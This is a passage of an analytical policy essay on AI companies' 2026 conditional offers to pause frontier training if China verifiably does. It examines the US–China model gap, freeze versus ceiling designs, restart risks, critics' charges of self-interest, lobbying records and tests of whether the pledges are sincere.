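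The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese models do well at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index estimates each test's difficulty and gives more credit for doing well on harder ones. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and the much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The mathematics problems were too easy to separate the two models, and developers can't train their models on an unpublished test.

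A strong model can perform unevenly across tasks. Kimi K3 topped a ranking for designing web pages, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks.

A month also represents more progress when the frontier is moving faster. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points on its index between the best open-weight and closed models, and counted it as four months. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, that gap would be about seven months, which implies that the frontier had been rising faster than usual.

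Finally, these estimates use release dates. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true gap is larger than the published one. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month.

### A freeze or a common ceiling

A mutual pause could freeze both sides where they are, which would keep the follower behind, or set a common ceiling that the follower could still advance to. The sample clause discussed earlier set a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP per model for both countries. Anthropic and Amodei didn't specify which design they meant in their 2026 offers.

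China would have obvious reasons to refuse a freeze that kept it behind the United States. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American total. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A freeze would also require inspectors to record each side's best model, even if it was secret, whereas a ceiling needs only one limit for both sides.

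A capability ceiling could leave the United States ahead, even if it applied equally to both countries, if American developers already had unreleased models above it. They could keep using those models for research unless the agreement prohibited it.

Suppose the United States is 8 months ahead, as CAISI estimated in April, and the pause lasts 18 months. Under a freeze, the United States is still 8 months ahead at the end. Under a ceiling at the American level, China catches up after 8 months if it continues at its usual speed, and the two countries have equally good models for the remaining 10. At half its usual speed, China catches up after 16 months, still before the pause ends. At one-third, it closes only 6 months of the gap.

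The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months, which implies that it would progress at one-third to two-thirds of its usual speed. At most speeds in that range, the American lead in deployed models would disappear within 18 months.

The other American advantages need not disappear with it. Suppose the Americans start with 10 units of chips and China with 1, and that after 18 months they have 16 and 2.5. Suppose also that researchers on both sides keep looking for better training methods but don't publish them, and that each year their methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three in the United States and two in China. Over 18 months, this gives the Americans an extra advantage of a factor of 3^1.5 / 2^1.5, or about 1.8.

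| | At the start | After a freeze | After a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead in deployed models | 8 months | 8 months | None, if China keeps at least half its usual speed |
| Chips, American to Chinese | 10 to 1 | 16 to 2.5 | 16 to 2.5 |
| American advantage in unpublished methods | None | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Overall advantage for a new training run | 10 times | About 12 times | About 12 times |

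China's share of the chips rises in this example, but the United States' advantage in the size of the model it could train still grows. If both sides' methods improved equally fast, that advantage would instead fall from 10 times to 6.4 times.

### What would keep changing during a pause

Chip production would favour the United States at first, because China can't yet make the most advanced chips in large numbers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next model, due in November, may not appear until 2027. These companies have an interest in calling the controls damaging, but the possible delay to Z.ai's model is consistent with their claims.

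Over a longer pause, the advantage could shift towards China. Chung writes that existing rules let China buy older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and that some experts think Chinese firms can use them to make Huawei's AI chips. Each month without new American models would give those firms more time to expand before a shortage of chips left China further behind in frontier AI. Either country could also stockpile chips unless the agreement set limits.

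Export controls favour the United States as long as it enforces them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its views on China as articles of faith. The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai are better evidence than Anthropic's testimony because they come from the companies the controls restrict.

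Smuggling and rented computing help China. Chung describes an active black market in banned chips, a compliance failure at TSMC that let Huawei obtain millions of advanced chips, and Chinese organisations that reportedly gained access to restricted chips through Amazon's cloud service. A pause would not end this trade, since smuggled chips would be just as useful when training resumed.

Washington might also relax the controls as part of a deal. It has already suspended restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies for one year in exchange for China suspending its controls on rare earths. Chung disapproves of the exchange, but it shows that the controls are negotiable. In the example above, if China bought enough chips to have 8 units instead of 2.5, the American hardware advantage would fall to two to one.

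Research into better methods probably favours the United States, though outsiders can't see most of it. American companies have more chips for experiments. They also publish less, so Chinese researchers see little of how the leading American models work, while American researchers can study the model weights and designs that Moonshot releases. But Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to its own inventions, including a way to process long texts with less computation. Chinese developers may therefore do better than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

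Model theft favours China, because the United States is ahead and has more to lose. Copying a model requires no training run, so China could steal the most advanced American models during a pause without breaking a limit on training. But a pause would also give American companies time to improve their security while they produced no newer models to steal, so losses from theft should shrink in the later months.

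Distillation would help China less as the pause went on, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models that had already been released but would eventually have little left to learn from them. It is unclear how much this would slow them. scaling01 finds that leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the second half of 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the relative ease of using methods that others have already discovered, or the choice to compare only the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories.

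Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best recent test of how much Chinese models depend on distilling American ones. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to copying. But Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July. Most of the work on the underlying model was therefore complete before the defences were strengthened, so the improvement is little evidence of how Moonshot would build its next large model from scratch.

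Deployment during a pause could favour either country. China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, and its factories would have 18 months to put existing models to use. The United States has far more chips for running models. If a pause freed those chips from training, American companies could serve more customers and run many more copies of the same model. The number of copies would matter more if both countries had equally good models.

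The military effects are the least certain, since neither government reveals much about how its forces use AI. Bauschard argues that a better model does not by itself produce AI-driven drones, which also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. China's manufacturing would give it an advantage in producing them. American forces would have an advantage in work that depends on computing power, such as searching large amounts of intelligence or looking for weaknesses in an enemy's software, and a pause on training would not limit either use.

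### The day training resumes

As soon as the pause ended, the country with more usable chips could start the larger training run. If the United States had the overall 12-fold advantage from the earlier example, a run that took it three months would take China almost three years.

That comparison assumes that each country uses all its chips for one training run, but American chips are divided among competing companies. If four companies held equal shares and the Chinese government made its developers pool their chips, each American company's advantage would be only about threefold, and China could match a three-month American run in about nine months. The US government could also arrange a pool, but the companies would have to share chips and secrets with their competitors.

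AI Futures Project calls unused or diverted compute "dry tinder" because it could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. Developers could also try 18 months of untested ideas all at once. A pause meant to reduce the danger could therefore end in a burst of development more dangerous than what it interrupted.

Both governments can foresee these shifts, which makes them less willing to join. Chinese officials might accept that a ceiling would let them catch up, but fear that the Americans would pull away within months of the restart. American officials might expect to pull ahead after the restart, but fear that an extension would give Chinese chipmakers time to close the hardware gap. China would then want a longer pause than the United States would.

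The fear also affects how the pause ends. A country that expects to be behind on the restart date has a reason to begin training a few weeks early. A rival that anticipates this has a reason to begin even earlier, and the agreement could break down well before it expires.

Raising the limit gradually would reduce the advantage of a large stockpile. Suppose the first limit after the pause were the largest training run China could complete in three months, and the limit then doubled every three months. The Americans could train a model twice that size after three months and four times that size after six, but they could not use their full 12-fold advantage for about 11 months. The gradual increase would give each side time to see what the other was building, but inspectors would have to stay after the pause ended.

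The two governments could limit chips as well as training. A cap on new data centres would stop chip stockpiles from growing, but it would preserve the American lead in hardware. Letting China build up to the American level would remove that lead, which the United States has spent years protecting. AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the agreement broke down. This would prevent either side from using its stockpile to race ahead after a breakdown, but each government would have to let the other put some of its most valuable infrastructure at risk.

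### Who would come out ahead

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win the AI race: building the open-weight model that everyone else uses, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's September plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Businesses in developing countries that build on these models may come to depend on Chinese technology.

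Leavy was criticising a plan that would bind American companies before China had agreed to one. A mutual pause would also stop Alibaba and Moonshot from training better models, but it would leave their existing ones in use around the world. If American companies kept their best models closed, Chinese models could keep gaining users throughout the pause. But download counts overstate that advantage, because one business may download the same model many times.

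The better argument that a pause would help China is that, under the ceiling, the United States would give up its current lead in models in return for advantages in chips and unpublished methods that it might not be able to use later. In the example, Chinese companies could sell models as good as the American ones for up to 10 months. If China then broke the agreement or its chip production grew faster than expected, the United States could not recover its lead.

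The argument that a pause would lock in an American lead is strongest for a freeze. China would be promising to stay behind, with fewer chips and less to learn from American releases, while American companies improved their security. Even under a ceiling, China might catch up and then face a much larger American training run on the day the pause ended. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This reassurance to Americans also gives Beijing a reason to suspect the offer.

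The lead may also be smaller than his argument requires. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined that the United States might be two years ahead and could spend six months of that making its systems safe, which would leave it 18 months ahead. If the lead were eight months, the same six months would leave it only two months ahead.

Bauschard doubts that a lead of a few months decides anything by itself. He thinks the important difference is in what one side can do to the other, such as launching a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. He also objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes that China would be able to control it as a weapon.

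A lead of a few months could matter more if AI takes over AI research. When the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead means tasks 16 times as long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that self-improving AI will compress innovation from months to "literally seconds", which is hard to reconcile with training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. But even with a two-month doubling time, a lead that Bauschard could reasonably dismiss in 2026 might be decisive a few years later.

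Fear of such a lead can be dangerous even before anyone gains one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, warning that China might act against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if it believed US companies were close to AGI. A freeze would leave Beijing with that fear throughout the pause. A ceiling would ease the fear for a time, but it would return as the restart approached unless the two governments had already agreed how fast each could resume.

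## Whether the pledges help coordination or excuse racing

A company whose pause depends on both governments can be fairly sure it will never have to stop, because each government has reasons to refuse. Critics of the 2026 offers see this as the offers' main attraction for companies. Reuters reports that Amodei rated China's chances of joining a pause as "very low" and added "but we should try". He also questioned whether such an agreement could last, and preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

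Suppose a one-year halt would cost a company $50 billion, and the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its condition will be met. The promise then has an expected cost of $1 billion, or less if the company could find a way out of it. The benefits begin immediately, since a reputation for caution can attract staff and customers and make legislators friendlier. The company can also blame Beijing for as long as the race continues. If these benefits are worth more than $1 billion, the company gains by making the promise even if it would hate to stop.

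People can use a rival's refusal to pause as an excuse without promising anything themselves. Axios reports that Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". He didn't say that the United States would pause if China did. A company that has made a conditional pledge has at least said when it could no longer use that excuse.

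### What the critics say

Some critics think the companies should stop without waiting for anyone, as Sacks invited them to do. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, regardless of what anyone else did. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

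A week later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the executives endorsing a slowdown had said which model it would delay. Anthropic answered in November by delaying its next model, but Google DeepMind still hasn't. The objection shows that a company chooses to make its restraint conditional, but not that one company stopping alone would slow the others.

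Other critics suspect a commercial motive. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor in Singapore, asks why a company about to sell shares would call for slowing the industry that gives those shares their value. He also cites a Financial Times report, published the same day as the June offer, that Anthropic had placed engineers at the US National Security Agency to help it use an AI model in offensive cyber operations. He considers neither fact disqualifying, but he thinks people should be wary of rules built around what the leading laboratories want.

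In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, according to Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Yet Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, and Mok suspects that money and politics influence what all these executives say. The timing of a share sale is therefore a poor guide to whether an executive's concern about safety is sincere.

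A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former US diplomat James Lewis said in a New York Post report by Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists other possible benefits:

- A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence.
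- Expensive safety standards and chip controls could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up.
- Laboratories that have spent enormous sums on their models could concentrate on making a profit from them.
- If progress stalled for technical reasons, a safety pause would be a convenient explanation.

These suspicions don't fit easily with the charge that the promises are empty. A company that expected to profit from a slowdown would have a selfish reason to keep its word, while one that promised only because it expected never to have to stop would want to avoid a slowdown. The same company might, however, want domestic rules that burden its smaller competitors but not a full halt with China. Evidence that Anthropic would gain from regulation therefore doesn't show that its offer to pause is insincere.

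Karpf's main objection is that Amodei's plan would let the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from funders with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

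This is a good criticism of a purely voluntary system. It is less damaging to Amodei's November proposals, in which the law would require evaluators. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal government in most areas, and that complying with AI laws should not shield companies from liability. A company trying to avoid outside control would have little reason to ask for either. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both, though he thinks Anthropic only sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing.

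### The case for making the offer anyway

A rival may learn from a conditional offer that a laboratory is willing to stop under some conditions. If Beijing assumed that no American laboratory would ever stop, it had no reason to work out terms on which one might. US officials, who would have to impose a verified pause, also learn that at least one major company would not fight it.

Offering to pause can also make it easier for others to agree. Mok reports that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's September essay appeared. The first executive to call for restraint risks looking weak to investors, but that risk is much smaller for the third or fourth.

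Diplomats can also use an offer before anyone accepts it. When a reporter asked about Amodei's December post, the Chinese foreign ministry commented on cooperating to slow AI down, which it might not have done unprompted. Meanwhile, Amodei's company avoids the losses it would suffer by stopping alone.

Someone who thinks a pause would prevent a catastrophe can sensibly offer one even if the chance of a deal is only 2%. But if the odds stay that low, the benefit of the offer is mostly hypothetical. A company can get credit for the offer without trying to raise those odds, but it should try if it wants the pause.

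### What followed the offers

No other leading laboratory publicly matched Anthropic's June offer in the following six months. Altman and Hassabis supported slowing down in September, but neither promised that his company would stop if its rivals verifiably did. The commitment to admit embedded evaluators, which had no condition attached, spread fastest. Altman made it on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

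The table covers the main developments after the June offer and how likely it is that the companies' proposals caused them.

| What happened | Evidence of a link | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse pacing, 12 September | Strong: all three named Amodei within nine hours of his essay | The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation had already raised alarm |
| Companies seek an antitrust exemption, autumn | Fairly strong: they wanted it for a coordinated slowdown | Some senators were apparently working on one already |
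| Customers sue over the slowdown, September | Strong: the suit is about the alleged coordination | None needed |
| US–China incident channel, September | Weak | The two governments had agreed to hold AI talks in May, before Anthropic's offer |
| White House accord, 29 September | Moderate: it included outside reviews, as Amodei had proposed | The government wanted a voluntary alternative to regulation |
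| OpenAI admits evaluators, November | Strong: Altman had promised to match Anthropic | OpenAI needed to restore confidence after its accidents |
| China's foreign ministry comments, December | Strong: a reporter had asked about Amodei's post | None needed, but the answer did not mention a pause |

Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman might therefore have endorsed pacing within weeks even without the essay. Amodei probably affected the timing and wording of Altman's endorsement more than his position.

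The offers also drew opposition. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) described an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Customers who say the pledges harmed them and critics who call the pledges empty can't both be entirely right. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers another reason to advise against a joint promise.

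These offers don't appear to have led either government to announce new funding for verifying a pause. The companies have let evaluators in at home, but they don't appear to have funded a system that could check Chinese data centres. By December, Anthropic had done more to slow itself than to help create the verification that its June offer depended on.

Washington restricted AI companies during 2026, though for different reasons. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June on Anthropic, which took its models offline while the two sides negotiated, and that the government also delayed the release of an OpenAI model. Hahn describes the order to Anthropic as suspending foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. These measures limited who could use a model, not whether the company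 could train a better one, but they show that the government can act quickly against a frontier developer when it wants to.

### Five signs of a serious offer

A sincere company and an insincere one can both make a conditional offer, so observers need to look at what else each does. These five signs would be harder or more expensive for an insincere company to produce:

1. **A precise condition.** The pledge names the developers that must stop and the evidence that would be enough. A vague condition lets the pledger reject any acceptance as inadequate.
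2. **Money and staff spent on meeting it.** If verification is the obstacle, the pledger pays people to work on verification.
3. **Lobbying that matches the words.** The company's lobbyists ask for the laws that a pause would need, and don't oppose the inspections it would depend on.
4. **A plan for the day the condition is met.** The company says which training it would stop, how soon, what its researchers would do instead and what would let it resume.
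5. **Some restraint in the meantime.** The company accepts a smaller limit now, as the European Union did by promising a 20% cut in emissions whatever other countries did.

A rough calculation shows how much such evidence could matter. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would make the offer. The offer alone then raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 60%. If half of the sincere companies that make the offer, but only a tenth of the insincere ones, would also pay for serious work on verification, seeing that work raises the probability to 88%. Seeing none lowers it to 45%, slightly below the original 50%.

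A sincere company might fail some of these tests for innocent reasons. It may not want to spend heavily on a deal it considers very unlikely, and naming exact terms could weaken its government's bargaining position. These reasons are a better excuse for a small verification budget than for having no plan, since a few employees could draft one in a month.

### What the lobbying records show

Lobbying disclosures list amounts and topics, but companies don't have to state which side they took. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*,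 a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

Lobbying spending kept rising as the slowdown debate grew. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was exaggerating when he told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg objected to a coordinated slowdown, spent $5.9 million in that quarter alone. Anthropic and OpenAI, which support a slowdown, had together spent less than that in six months.

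The companies' lobbying matches their words most clearly on antitrust, since a joint slowdown could be illegal without an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

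The request for an antitrust exemption has also given critics their best example of self-interest. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. If it does, the companies would need no exemption. Felstead's analysis suggests that a joint pause with inspections and penalties would need one. The exemption's breadth matters most. A temporary, government-supervised exemption covering only training limits would fit the stated purpose, but a broad one could also protect agreements on prices or customers.

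Political donations are much larger than lobbying budgets. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI regulation, Earle reports. The group gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, one of the legislators who later urged the laboratories to set up a pacing framework. Bores lost to a fellow Democrat after rival AI firms, including a group linked to OpenAI, attacked him.

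### How the companies and governments do

Anthropic does best on restraint. None of the steps it announced in November depended on China. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Investors took the November delay calmly, but the company couldn't have been sure they would.

Anthropic's lobbying mostly fits its call for regulation, but fits its offer to pause with China less well. Amodei supports three bills meant to tighten controls on chips or chipmaking equipment, and Mowshowitz lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills could give Washington something to offer in exchange for a pause, but they could also convince Beijing that no deal is possible. Tracking exported chips would also help inspectors later. Anthropic fails the first and fourth tests. Hahn asked in June what a pause would be "toward",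 meaning what researchers would have to achieve before development could resume. There is no answer in Anthropic's offer or Amodei's December post.

OpenAI has made no conditional pause pledge, so only its support for slowing down can be tested. It has twice stopped some training, but both times after an accident, and it has given evaluators access on narrower terms than Altman promised. Its lobbying is the weakest part of its record. Axios reports that Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite", and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Defeating a state bill leaves audits voluntary because there is no national standard, though OpenAI could reply that it wants a single national one, since its September proposals included independent assessment.

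Google DeepMind has done the least to back up its words. Hassabis said in January that he thought he would support a universal pause, and in September that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". He has also proposed a standards body for the industry, which could one day help run a pause. The company has not announced a delay, a waiting period or a plan for stopping. Google's lobbying total is weak evidence of its position on a pause, because the company lobbies on many other subjects.

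| | Precise condition? | Resources spent on meeting it? | Lobbying fits? | Plan for the day? | Restraint meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Some: evaluators at home, little on checking China | Partly: yes on regulation, unclear on China | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | No pledge | Some: evaluators with limited access | Mixed: opposed some state audits | No | Yes, mainly after accidents |
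| Google DeepMind | No: all companies and countries | None announced | Unclear | No | None announced |
| US government | No offer | None announced for a pause | Not applicable | No | Some, on national security grounds |
| Chinese government | No offer | None announced for a pause | Not applicable | No | Some, through reviews before release |

The two governments have the weakest records, because neither has said it would pause, even conditionally. Bessent treats China's refusal as a fact, but there is no public sign that Washington has asked. Beijing can just as fairly say that the Americans won't stop, since Trump has said so.

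Beijing could test Amodei's offer by accepting it in principle and asking for his terms. Anthropic would then have to name the training it would stop and the inspections it would accept, or show that it had no answer. The White House would also find it harder to say that the Chinese won't pause. China would give up very little by asking, because it could keep training models until the two governments had agreed on the details.
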